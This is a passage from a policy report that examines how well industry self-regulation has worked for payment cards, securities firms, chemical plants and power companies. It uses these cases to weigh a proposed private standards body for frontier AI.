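As fraud moved online, the standard fell behind and needed updating. In 2018 criminals changed the code on British Airways' website to copy customers' card details as they typed them, affecting 380,000 transactions. The method is now common because a typical shopping site runs many scripts (small programs) supplied by other companies for advertising, analytics and payment. A thief who tampers with one of them can read what a customer types, even if the shop never stores a card number. Source Defense, which sells protection against these attacks, studied 7,075 websites for Verizon's 2024 report and found 3,636 scripts with access to payment data.

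The Council addressed this in version 4.0, published in March 2022. Verizon (2023) called it the largest change since 2004 and counted 64 new requirements. Version 3.2.1 expired on March 31, 2024, and version 4.0.1, a lightly corrected release, became the only active version at the end of that year. Thirteen of the new requirements applied at once. The other 51, which became compulsory on March 31, 2025, include a second proof of identity for anyone who logs in to systems that hold card data, passwords of at least 12 characters, an inventory of every script on a payment page, and a way to detect changes to the page.

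The script rules are the clearest case of the standard becoming stricter in response to a particular kind of attack, but the deadline for following them came almost seven years after the British Airways theft. Supporters of industry-written AI standards expect them to adapt much faster than law, and the card standard has a mixed record on this. The Council had a two-year revision cycle in 2009 and a three-year cycle by 2014, and it issued smaller updates in between, including new login rules in 2016. But more than eight years passed between the releases of versions 3.0 and 4.0. Congress might have taken longer, or written a rule that became obsolete. Still, the card standard's record gives little support to the idea that a private body will revise its rules every few months.

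In January 2025, two months before the deadline, the Council also dropped the script rules for online merchants that hand the whole payment process to another company and qualify for the shortest questionnaire. These merchants now have to confirm that their site is not open to script attacks, but they need not keep the inventory or watch for changes to the page. The exception spares many small shops a task they would probably have done badly. But it also relies on merchants to judge whether their own sites are safe, after Rahaman and colleagues had shown how little many shops know about the flaws in theirs.

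## Did securities firms police one another?

Securities firms policed one another well when a member's misconduct would cost other members money, and much less well when it cost customers. They made each other pay for and deliver shares without outside prompting, but enforced customer-protection rules mostly after the SEC, a scandal or an outside researcher had embarrassed them. Unlike the card networks, they have worked under a supervisor, the SEC, since 1934, so their record is the closest test of the body that Thomas, Google and Hassabis want for frontier AI.

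### The exchange as a private club

In 1869 the New York Stock Exchange merged with a rival and gave a 42-member governing committee all its power to make rules and judge cases, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*. The committee could fine, suspend or expel anyone whose conduct was "inconsistent with just and equitable principles of trade." In 1888 New York's highest court ruled, in *Belton v. Hatch*, that the exchange had the same standing as a private club, so judges largely left its decisions alone. Time magazine noted in the 1930s that a member who lost a case could not appeal.

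The exchange used these powers to make members keep their bargains. An arbitration committee settled contract disputes. Stringham (2016), an economist who thinks markets can often govern themselves, writes that the exchange spent hours making sure that the people it admitted could deliver what they promised, so buyers hardly had to think about it. Members had good reason to do this, because a broker who defaulted hurt the member on the other side of the trade.

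Members were just as strict about minimum commissions, which dated back to the 1792 brokers' agreement that led to the exchange. The rule stopped brokers from undercutting one another, so customers paid higher commissions.

The exchange was gentler with manipulators. A committee investigated them, but the governing committee tended to be lenient unless they threatened the exchange itself. After the crash of 1929, the exchange made brokers sign ethics agreements and delisted a few companies. But according to the SEC Historical Society, it refused President Hoover's request to outlaw stock pools, in which several traders together pushed up a share's price and then sold to outsiders. Pools made money for members, mostly at the expense of people who did not belong to the exchange.

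The exchange lost its independence because of that refusal. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required exchanges to register with the new SEC and enforce federal law as well as their own rules. Roosevelt's drafters never seriously considered having officials run exchanges day to day, mainly because it seemed impractical. Richard Whitney, the exchange's president, still told them they were making "a great mistake," because the exchange was "a perfect institution."

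### What the Whitney scandal changed

Four years later the exchange expelled Whitney for embezzlement. As a trustee of its Gratuity Fund, which supported the families of dead members, he had taken $657,000 in bonds and $221,508 in cash, according to the History News Network. In November 1937 the fund demanded its property back. Whitney's brother George, a partner at J. P. Morgan & Co., borrowed $1,082,000 from another partner, Thomas Lamont, so that the property could be returned. Neither partner reported the theft to the exchange's authorities, and Whitney stayed in business until March 1938.

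The SEC blamed an "unwritten code of silence," in a report that Time's *Markets* excerpted in 1938. The bank replied that nobody could have hidden the matter from the exchange, because an exchange vice president who chaired the fund had demanded the property. That defense may help the bank, but if it is true, it makes the exchange look worse, because a senior officer had good reason to suspect a serious crime, recovered the exchange's money, and left Whitney free to handle other people's money for months.

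The scandal ended a system that was already under pressure. Specialists, who ran the trading in particular shares, and other floor traders owned half the seats on the exchange but held two-thirds of the seats on its board. Brokers who served the public wanted reform because they needed customers to come back, and they worked closely with the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas. Hours after expelling Whitney, the exchange adopted a new constitution with a smaller board, a professional staff and a full-time paid president. That fall Douglas threatened to use his power to separate the business of brokers from that of dealers, and the exchange agreed to better audits, new capital requirements and rules on members' debts.

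The exchange took no action against Whitney's friends and other members involved in the affair. In December 1938, SEC staff wrote in a draft statement, which the SEC Historical Society reproduces, that self-regulation would not be in balance until the exchange applied its rules to "the little fellow and the big shot alike."

Also in 1938, the Maloney Act extended supervised self-regulation to the over-the-counter market, where dealers traded by telephone instead of on an exchange floor. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The FINRA Donation*, the SEC largely drafted the first version of the bill, and an industry committee drawn mostly from large firms then revised it. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered under the act in August 1939. Douglas thought of the government's role as a loaded shotgun that it kept behind the door and hoped never to use.

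### From volunteers to the 1975 amendments

For two decades the SEC hardly used it. The NASD relied on committees of members who also had their own firms to run. In 1947 its staff could examine a third of members' main offices each year, which the SEC considered enough, and the NASD did not have full-time examiners in every district until 1962 (SEC Historical Society).

Two specialists at the American Stock Exchange, a father and son, illegally sold more than a million unregistered shares, and Congress ordered the SEC to study the whole market. The Special Study of 1963 concluded that the NASD relied too much on committees and lacked professional management. The study's staff also found over-the-counter dealers who refused to trade at the prices they quoted, traded ahead of their customers, and shared information about customers' orders. The NASD hired more people and by 1973 had 100 staff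 at its headquarters and 300 in the field, according to the SEC Historical Society. But in the 1990s the SEC again found dealers ignoring their own quotes and sharing information about customers' orders.

The New York Stock Exchange had always been best at disciplining members that could not pay their debts, but this became harder in the late 1960s. Trading grew faster than brokers' back offices could handle, firms lost track of the securities they held, and more than a hundred firms failed or merged. The exchange let some troubled members operate with less capital than its rules required. Members were glad to punish a single firm, but when many large firms were in trouble at once, strict enforcement would have spread the losses to everyone else. In 1970 Congress created an insurance fund for brokers' customers.

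The SEC could do little about such failures except cancel an exchange's registration or write a rule itself. Cancelling the New York Stock Exchange's registration would have closed the country's main stock market, so nobody took that threat seriously. The SEC did move against the tiny San Francisco Mining Exchange in 1966. SEC Historical Society historians date the change in the SEC's power to the Securities Acts Amendments of 1975, which let it approve or reject nearly every rule change by a self-regulatory organization (SRO), rewrite SRO rules, and censure or restrict an SRO that failed to enforce them.

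Under pressure from the SEC, the New York Stock Exchange also ended fixed commissions on May 1, 1975, and let its members compete on price. Large institutions were trading far more than before, and the rigid schedule no longer suited the market (Financial History, 2025). Members had enforced minimum commissions for 183 years, longer than they had enforced any rule that protected customers.

FINRA dates from 2007, when the NASD merged with the parts of the New York Stock Exchange that examined and disciplined member firms. Many large firms had belonged to both, so the merger ended a lot of duplicate examinations.

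### How the SEC supervises FINRA

To change a rule, FINRA files a proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and approves it if it is consistent with the 1934 Act. The SEC normally has 45 days to decide but can take up to 240 if it opens a full proceeding. It can also act much faster, as in April 1996, when it temporarily approved a reorganization of the NASD one day after the NASD filed it (SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Order Granting Temporary Accelerated Approval*, 1996). Some routine changes take effect on filing, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SEC can also add to, delete or amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

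FINRA checks compliance mainly through examinations. About 560 examiners and 106 supervisors covered some 4,800 firms at the end of 2008, according to FINRA (2009). They visited each firm every one, two or four years, depending on how risky it looked. FINRA also conducted more than 6,500 examinations in 2008 in response to complaints, tips and referrals, as it told the Senate in *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*.

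A contested case first goes to a panel made up of a FINRA hearing officer and, usually, two people from the industry. The losing side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, most of whose members come from outside the industry, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court. Most cases settle before a hearing.

People from outside the industry hold a majority on FINRA's board. Member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors: three from small firms, one from a medium-sized firm and three from large firms. This keeps the biggest brokerages from choosing all seven, but member firms still pay for the organization that examines them.

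Until 1983 a broker could stay out of the NASD, and from the mid-1960s the SEC itself examined the firms that did. Comparing customers' losses at the two kinds of firm would have been a fair test of whether an industry body or a government agency polices brokers better. Nobody seems to have made that comparison, and there has been no similar group of non-members since Congress made membership compulsory.

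### The missing eighths

In the early 1990s American shares traded in eighths of a dollar. On Nasdaq, the electronic market that the NASD owned, competing dealers called market makers each quoted one price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it. The gap between the best buying price and the best selling price, called the inside spread, was a cost to customers. If the best quotes were $20 and $20.25, a customer who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost $250, compared with $125 if the quotes were $20 and $20.125.

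Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, studied quotes from all of 1991 for 100 of the most active Nasdaq stocks. They compared them with 100 stocks of similar price and size on the New York and American exchanges, where dealers used the whole range of eighths. For 70 of the Nasdaq stocks, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted an odd eighth such as $20 1/8 or $20 3/8, so the spread in those stocks could hardly ever fall below 25 cents. Neither differences in trading activity nor the theory that traders use round prices to bargain faster explained the pattern. Christie and Schultz raised the possibility that the dealers were colluding without an explicit agreement.

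Several national newspapers reported the finding on May 26 and 27, 1994. On the 27th, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using many more odd eighths, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half, according to *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-8th Quotes* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994). Apple's dealers did the same on the next trading day. Christie and colleagues found that virtually all the individual dealers in Apple and Microsoft had changed their quotes together.

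Godek's *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (1996) attributed the pattern to preference trading rather than collusion. In preference trading, a broker sends orders to a chosen dealer who promises to match the best price anyone is quoting. A dealer who quotes a better price under this system wins few extra orders, and so has little reason to quote one. This is a real weakness of the market's design, and the sudden change in May 1994 does not refute Godek's explanation, since innocent dealers might also have changed their quotes for fear of a lawsuit.

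Stronger evidence came from recordings of dealers' phone calls. SEC staff listened to thousands of hours of them and took testimony from traders, and the SEC published its findings on the NASD in August 1996. Traders described a convention under which a dealer whose own buying and selling prices were at least 75 cents apart quoted only in quarters of a dollar. Quotes for more than 80 percent of domestic stocks on Nasdaq's main list followed it. Traders who broke it by quoting an odd eighth got calls asking what they were doing, and other dealers sometimes refused to trade with them. One trader said he had given in as a junior because he wanted other dealers to accept him.

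Preference trading helps explain why dealers cared so much about one another's quotes. They filled their own customers' orders at the best price anyone quoted, so one dealer's better quote reduced everyone's profit. The same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally on Instinet, a private trading system whose prices did not affect what the public paid. The Justice Department found no sign that the dealers had all met and agreed on the convention, but telephone calls were enough to enforce it.

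### What the NASD knew

The NASD had known about the problem for years. In June 1990 its Trading Committee discussed the convention and the telephone calls, and left the matter to a traders' association. In 1992 a senior NASD executive described the missing eighths and the pressure on dealers in a memo to top management, and recommended protecting dealers who offered better prices. The NASD did not investigate either time. It saw wide spreads mostly as a commercial problem, because they might persuade companies to list their shares on the New York Stock Exchange instead.

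After Christie and Schultz published, the NASD issued denials and paid for research to discredit their findings. In one contract with an outside economist, it kept the right to stop publication for $1,000, in case the results were bad publicity.

The NASD also brought few cases over rules that cost market makers money. The SEC counted formal disciplinary cases against firms that belonged to both the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange, which included most of the largest:

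| Offense | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to trade at a quoted price | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Quoting too wide a spread | 4 | 17 | 19 | 65 | 44 |
| Misreporting trades | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 16 |

The NASD brought only two cases in 1994 over dealers refusing to honor their quotes, although a few small firms filed several thousand complaints about this after using a new route for their orders. The SEC opened its inquiry that fall, and the NASD brought 13 such cases in 1995. The rule limiting wide spreads gave dealers another reason to discourage competition. It capped each dealer's spread at 125 percent of the average of the three narrowest spreads in a stock, so if three dealers narrowed their spreads, the others had to follow or break the rule.

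The NASD was much tougher on the firms that complained. These firms used the Small Order Execution System, which automatically filled small orders at the dealers' quoted prices. Market makers hated it because fast traders could trade against their out-of-date quotes. The NASD set up a telephone line for reporting violations of the system's rules and sent examiners on special sweeps. In New York, a committee drawn largely from market-making firms delayed applications from likely users of the system. Similar committees across the country decided which cases the staff could bring and then judged those cases.

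The SEC censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. The Spokesman-Review reported that the NASD emphasized the reforms it had already made. In late 1994 it had appointed a committee under former senator Warren Rudman, which recommended separating the regulator from the market. The NASD did so in 1996 and gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board. In the settlement, it promised to take charging decisions away from the members' committees, bring in professional hearing officers, and keep records from which every order could be reconstructed. It committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement and agreed to propose a rule barring dealers from coordinating quotes or punishing competitors who offered better ones.

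The SEC also changed the market itself. In January 1997 it began phasing in rules that put dealers' prices on systems like Instinet into Nasdaq's public best quote (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb 2003). Dealers also had to display a customer's order if it offered a better price than their own. This reform did not depend on the NASD catching misconduct. The Justice Department had settled with 24 dealers in July 1996, and investors who sued the dealers later received about $1 billion in settlements.

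The SEC admitted that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market. It had held its stronger powers since 1975, and the NASD had known of the convention since at least 1990, but the SEC acted only after two professors published a study based on ordinary price data. An equally bad practice that left no trace in public data might have lasted much longer.

### Stanford and Madoff

FINRA's worst failures came soon after its creation. In 2009, four of its governors from outside the industry reviewed its handling of two Ponzi schemes, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with money from later ones. In one, Allen Stanford sold supposed certificates of deposit from his offshore bank. The NASD received credible warnings about them from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. The SEC's Fort Worth office sent a five-page letter in July 2005 that explained why the returns were "too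 good to be true."

The NASD's Dallas office dropped its fraud inquiry into Stanford because staff were unsure whether its certificates were securities, and so whether the NASD had any authority over them. The investigation did lead to a $10,000 fine for misleading advertising. Senior managers in Washington did not see the SEC's letter until December 2008. Stanford's customers held about $1.5 billion of the certificates in October 2004 and about $7.2 billion when the SEC shut the program down in February 2009.

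Bernard Madoff was harder to catch, and the review found no sign that anyone had warned FINRA about him. He had been chairman of Nasdaq, and his brokerage firm was a member of the NASD. He ran his fraud through an investment advisory business that he kept on a separate floor, with separate bank accounts, and left out of his broker filings. When the fraud ended, customers' statements showed about $64 billion, most of it invented profit.

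Examiners from FINRA and the NASD visited Madoff's brokerage at least every other year for two decades, according to FINRA's testimony. They relied almost entirely on data from the firm. In 2006 the SEC made Madoff register as an investment adviser. FINRA operated the registration database, but its examiners had no direct access to his entries. They also noticed large, recurring payments from Madoff to a related firm that brought in investors, but did not pursue them.

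FINRA's governors thought its biggest handicap with Madoff was that it had no power over investment advisers, and they wanted Congress to grant it, which Congress has never done. The lack of that power was a fair explanation for part of the failure, but not for Stanford, where FINRA's own staff misjudged their authority. In *Statement From FINRA Chairman and CEO Richard G. Ketchum*, Ketchum promised to use the lessons to strengthen FINRA. FINRA set up a central fraud unit, and the governors told it to start checking firms' data against outside sources such as banks.

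The SEC, a government agency, did no better. It received detailed warnings about Madoff and examined him several times, but its examiners never obtained trading data from an independent source, according to a September 2009 review for the SEC's inspector general. Such data would probably have exposed the fictitious trades. The SEC's Fort Worth office had suspected Stanford since 1997. Both cases are strong evidence against examinations that rely on the word of the firm under examination. They are weak evidence on whether industry or government makes a better examiner.

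### Brokers who offend again

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) examines the employment and disciplinary records of all 1.2 million financial advisers registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015. These records are a much better measure of everyday discipline than famous frauds. About 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, defined as a regulatory or criminal offense or a customer dispute that ended in the customer's favor. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, even compared with colleagues in the same firm, place and year.

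Employers were fairly strict. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs within a year. But 44 percent of those found work at another firm in the industry within a year, often at one that employed more past offenders. More than one in seven advisers at Oppenheimer had a misconduct record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. In their 2019 journal article, Egan and colleagues reported that about a third of advisers with a record were repeat offenders.

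FINRA has the power to keep such people out. Between 2004 and 2008, FINRA and its predecessors barred an average of 433 people, expelled 21 firms and collected about $97 million in fines a year. That is far more punishment than the card networks have ever made public. But 433 people is few compared with the roughly 45,000 advisers who had a record at any one time, if 7 percent of the 650,000 then registered had one. Many of those records were for customer disputes that would not justify a lifetime ban, but FINRA could have watched repeat offenders more closely.

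Egan and colleagues also found the same patterns among investment advisers, whom the SEC supervises directly. The comparison is weak because most of these advisers were also registered as brokers, but it gives no reason to blame self-regulation alone. The study was possible only because FINRA publishes each broker's record. The card networks don't publish such records for merchants or assessors.

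FINRA responded slowly to repeat offenders. A rule that the SEC approved in 2021 lets it make firms with unusually bad records set aside money or accept limits on their business. FINRA also imposed its largest penalty that year, a $57 million fine on the online broker Robinhood plus about $12.6 million for customers. Most fines are far smaller. Law360's *FINRA Fines Tastytrade Over Best Execution Rule Compliance* reports that the online broker Tastytrade agreed in July 2026 to pay $850,000 over claims that it had not properly checked whether customers were getting good prices. The offense resembles the Nasdaq problem, but this time FINRA acted before there was a national scandal.

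### Why antitrust immunity depends on the SEC

The New York Stock Exchange once believed that, because it ran a market, it was entitled to decide whom its members could deal with. In 1959 it ordered them to cut their private telephone and teletype lines to two Dallas firms run by Harold Silver, who was not a member. It gave him no reason and no hearing. Silver sued under antitrust law, and the Supreme Court ruled for him in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963).

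The Court started from the rule that an agreement among competitors to cut off a rival is normally illegal. The 1934 Act contained no general exemption for exchanges, so a court could infer one only where the Act could not work without it, and only to the minimum extent necessary. The SEC had no power to review this decision by the exchange. If antitrust courts also stayed out, nobody could have stopped the exchange from abusing its power, so the Court held it liable.

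The 1975 ruling applied the same reasoning but protected fixed commissions, because the SEC was actively reviewing them. The SEC had never approved the dealers' convention of avoiding odd eighths, so the Justice Department was free to sue them even though they belonged to a supervised SRO. Immunity covers the rules that an agency oversees, but not every understanding the members reach among themselves.

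### The Alpine case and private power

The Constitution also limits SROs. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let a private body help carry out federal law only if a government agency keeps control. Courts long assumed that the SEC's review of SRO rules and penalties satisfied this test, but the Utah brokerage Alpine Securities has argued for years that it does not.

FINRA accused Alpine of misappropriating more than $54.5 million from customers through excessive fees and misuse of funds, according to Carlton Fields' *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement*. In March 2022, a FINRA panel ordered Alpine to pay $2.3 million and expelled it. FINRA later said Alpine was violating an order to stop some of its conduct and began a faster proceeding that could have closed the firm before the SEC reviewed the case.

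In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC has fully reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review has run out, as Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* explains. A broker generally cannot do business with the public without belonging to FINRA, so expulsion would probably have destroyed the firm before the SEC could correct a mistake. The court let the rest of FINRA's proceeding continue. It did not decide whether FINRA's officials must be appointed by the government, but Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) warned that the court had recognized legal theories that later challengers could use.

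The extra review required by the ruling protects a firm from a mistaken or biased SRO, but during that time it also leaves customers with a firm that the SRO wants to close. SROs are supposed to act faster than government agencies, and the ruling slows them down when speed matters most.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal on June 2, 2025, which left FINRA's structure intact but open to later challenges (Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025)). In the trial court, on April 23, 2026, Judge Beryl Howell dismissed most of the claims by Alpine and an affiliated firm because they had not adequately argued them. She ruled that their demand for a jury trial belonged in an appeals court (Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026)). Alpine plans to appeal (Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat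 in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*).

On June 16, 2026, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati ruled in *Smith v. SEC* that FINRA could discipline Eric Smith, a brokerage owner who had never registered with it, but the judges also questioned whether such cases belong before in-house panels instead of juries (InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026)). In another case, *Kielczewski v. SEC*, the Washington Legal Foundation argued in a July 2026 brief that FINRA's hearing officers need a constitutional appointment because FINRA enforces federal law on behalf of the SEC.

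If that argument wins, the government would probably have to appoint the people who judge FINRA's cases, or the SEC would have to hear the cases itself. FINRA would lose some of its independence from whoever runs the SEC, which Thomas wanted a private board to protect. Its member firms may get some relief sooner. Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead* reports that FINRA appeared open in July 2026 to outside recommendations that experts said would give firms more chances to defend themselves and make it easier to get credit for cooperating.

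## What makes an industry body enforce its rules?

An industry body tends to enforce its rules when members would otherwise suffer from one another's failures, or when a government would otherwise enforce rules itself. Both conditions have applied to stockbrokers. They made each other honor trades from the start, and their industry body, the NASD, brought more cases against Nasdaq dealers once the SEC began investigating. Economists have modeled why this happens, and the records of chemical plants, power companies and nuclear operators show how well the explanation holds.

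### Why members prefer lax enforcement

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, modeled a self-regulatory organization (SRO) that polices fraud by its own members. Customers invest through brokers, and only the broker sees the return, so a broker who earned a good return can report a poor one and keep the difference. The SRO chooses how many reports of poor returns to investigate and how to punish lying, with the aim of making its members as well off as possible. A government agency that acts in customers' interests sees the SRO's choice and can add its own investigations. Brokers then compete for customers.

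A broker can be kept honest by the fear of an investigation or by a success fee, due only on good results, that is large enough to remove the incentive to lie. The fewer the investigations, the larger the fee has to be. Competition cannot push the fee below that level, because a broker who accepted less would have a reason to cheat, and customers would know it. Brokers can therefore all earn more if their self-regulatory organization (SRO) rarely investigates, even if they compete on everything else.

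This example uses invented numbers and follows the model's assumptions. An investment returns $100 or $200 with equal probability. An SRO investigation costs $20 and a government one costs $40, and customers pay for both in advance. A broker caught lying forfeits the hidden $100. Brokers dislike risk and value money at its square root. Customers have alternatives worth between $60 and $160, spread evenly, and invest only if the broker offers more.

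If the SRO investigates 20 percent of the $100 reports, a lying broker has an 80 percent chance of keeping $100, which is worth 0.8 × √100 = 8. An honest broker's fee must be worth as much, so it has to be $64, since √64 = 8. If the SRO investigates a share *p* of the reports, the fee is $100 × (1 − *p*)².

| Who investigates | Share of $100 reports | Broker's fee on a good result | Customer's average return after costs | Customers who invest, out of 100 | Members' total welfare |
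|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRO, with no government threat | 20% | $64 | $116 | 56 | 224 |
| SRO 20%, government 60% | 80% | $4 | $134 | 74 | 74 |
| SRO, heading off the government | 80% | $4 | $140 | 80 | 80 |
| Government alone | 80% | $4 | $132 | 72 | 72 |

Without the threat of government investigations, the SRO chooses an investigation rate of 20 percent, because a lower rate would raise the fee but drive away too many customers. With that threat, the government makes up any shortfall below its preferred rate of 80 percent, so a lax SRO can no longer keep the fee high. Its members would also lose customers because of the cost of the government's investigations. They do best if the SRO adopts the 80 percent rate itself, so that the government never has to investigate.

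Customers would like the SRO to go to 90 percent, because its investigations are cheap. Government investigations cost more, so the government would not think the last 10 points worth the expense, and the SRO has no reason to go beyond 80. As DeMarzo and colleagues put it, the SRO does "just enough to pre-empt any government enforcement." A weaker agency therefore leads to a weaker SRO. If a government investigation cost $80 instead of $40, the government would stop at 60 percent, and so would the SRO. For frontier AI, the threat of enforcement would have to come from an agency like the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose leadership has been unstable.

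In *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (2014), Van Koten and Ortmann tested the model in a laboratory game where participants played the SRO and the government. In the main version, light enforcement earned the SRO 17 points if the government stayed out but only 10 if it stepped in. Heavy enforcement earned the SRO 11 points and left the government no reason to step in. The participants behaved largely as the model predicts.

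The result depends on the government seeing how much the SRO really investigates. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and meta-regulation*, drops this assumption and lets the SRO announce strict enforcement and then do less. The government then cannot trust the announcement and investigates for itself, and the SRO stops investigating altogether. Customers get $132, as in the last row of the table, instead of $140. Van Koten proposes that the government check that the SRO does what it announced and punish it if it doesn't. An agency supervising an AI body would likewise need to see the body's examination files as well as its rulebook.

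The economic model assumes conditions more favorable to self-regulation than those in frontier AI, because its victims are customers who can take their money elsewhere. *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2000), which presents an earlier version, found that enforcement becomes stricter as customers' alternatives improve. A hospital attacked by criminals using a stolen AI model may never have bought anything from the model's developer, and so may have no business to withdraw. Without the threat of government intervention, an AI industry body would have even less reason than a brokers' body to protect such a victim.

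### Doing enough to stop a law

In the brokers' model, the government already has the power to investigate. Frontier AI companies face only the chance that Congress will pass a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998, published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000) models firms that voluntarily cut pollution to avoid legislation.

The firms first choose how much pollution to cut. Citizens then decide whether to organize and lobby for a law, and the firms lobby against them. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods under whatever rules result. Because lobbying takes money and effort, citizens will settle for less than a law would give them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would be worth $100 million to citizens and that winning it would cost them $30 million. Voluntary cuts worth less than $70 million would not stop them from lobbying,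 but cuts worth somewhat more could, even if they were worth less than the law.

How much firms do voluntarily depends on how hard it is for citizens to organize. If it is very hard, firms do nothing, because no law is coming. As it gets easier, they have to offer larger voluntary cuts. If it becomes very easy, they may decide that a law is inevitable and stop offering cuts. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn that subsidies for consumer groups can backfire, although the same subsidies can also get firms to act when they had been doing nothing.

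The data cover 17 toxic chemicals whose releases no law then limited. Their releases fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, after Congress required companies to report them publicly. States with more members of conservation groups per person had lower releases for the same value of industrial output. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency also asked firms to cut these chemicals voluntarily. Over the next three years releases of the 17 fell by 42 percent, compared with 22 percent for other reported chemicals. These results fit the theory, but the figures begin only in 1987, so nobody can compare the fall with the trend before disclosure.

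In the model, the public gains whenever firms' voluntary cuts head off a law. Citizens could still have lobbied for a law, and the cuts would have left them with a stricter outcome if they had, so if they choose not to lobby, they must be at least as well off. This conclusion requires that one side's lobbying have little effect on how well the other side's works. It also requires that firms be unable to reverse their cuts, for example because they have built them into a factory. A promise to test AI models is much easier to reverse. If companies make such a promise and then weaken their tests after a bill dies, the public has given up its chance of a law for almost nothing.

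People may also settle for voluntary rules too easily. The *American Political Science Review* paper *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programs made voters, activists and government officials less likely to seek strict government rules, especially if every company in the industry had joined. The paper's theory assumes that citizens can judge what a voluntary program is worth, but few voters could judge whether an AI developer's test for biological risk is any good.

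### Responsible Care, a program without penalties

The American chemical industry set up a program of this kind. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. The program had ten principles and six codes listing more than 100 management practices.

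The codes required companies to take certain steps but set no targets for results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose how much. Each year it graded its own progress in a report signed by its chief executive, which nobody outside had to verify. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel members but had not expelled any for breaking the codes.

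In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, using data from 1987 to 1996 on about 1,500 companies with 3,606 plants. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the plant with others of similar size making similar products. Companies whose plants were dirtier than others in the same line of business were more likely to join. King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than other companies, and in one of their two statistical models members improved more slowly.

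Their explanation is that when every member can display the same badge, outsiders have trouble picking out the worst polluters, who then feel less pressure to improve. Another possible explanation is that companies that found pollution unusually hard to reduce joined to get help, and they might have done even worse without it.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with that possibility in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a later study of 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. They predicted each company's membership partly from conditions at its other plants. For example, local rules in New Jersey might push a company toward joining, but they should not by themselves change how much its Louisiana plant pollutes. Members' plants still did not reduce pollution per employee more than comparable plants did. In several versions of the test, their toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7 to 9 percent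 higher, which would cancel about a year of the industry's average improvement.

Two studies with different methods found that Responsible Care had no benefit for emissions, which its pollution code was meant to reduce. Emissions are only part of what the program covered, and the number of employees is a rough measure of a plant's output. The program may even have helped prevent stricter laws that would have covered members and non-members alike. If so, comparing the two groups would miss the program's largest harm. Both studies' data end before 2002, when the association introduced outside certification.

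### Which companies keep their promises

Responsible Care lacked both penalties and inspections, so it cannot show which mattered more. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) comes closer to an answer by studying American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of the plants had promised to police themselves under an Environmental Protection Agency policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations.

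Short and Toffel found that plants were more likely to keep a promise to regulate themselves if inspectors closely watched them and their competitors. Plants were less likely to keep the promise if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment, and significantly less likely if they had poor records. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on a company's existing wish to behave well but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

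*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a companion study by Toffel and Short, examined accidental and other abnormal releases of toxic pollution. On average, releases fell at plants that had committed to police themselves, and regulators then inspected those plants less. But releases fell only at plants with clean records. Among plants with more violations, the commitment did not predict future releases, so regulators had no good reason to inspect them less.

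These findings suggest that close inspection works better than occasional harsh enforcement. They also suggest that the same voluntary scheme can work for one AI developer and fail for another, so a good result at the most careful company is weak evidence of how the scheme will work at the rest. Companies usually volunteer because they expect to comply, so a voluntary scheme's early record will probably look better than its later one.

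### The power grid before and after 2003

American power companies set their own reliability rules for almost 40 years. They founded the North American Electric Reliability Council in 1968, after a blackout across the Northeast in 1965. The Council set standards for keeping the grid stable, and companies had good reason to follow them, because one company's mistake can cut off power to its neighbors. But the Council could not fine anyone. By the late 1990s it was asking Congress to make the standards compulsory, because new competition in electricity markets had made companies less willing to bear costs for each other's benefit.

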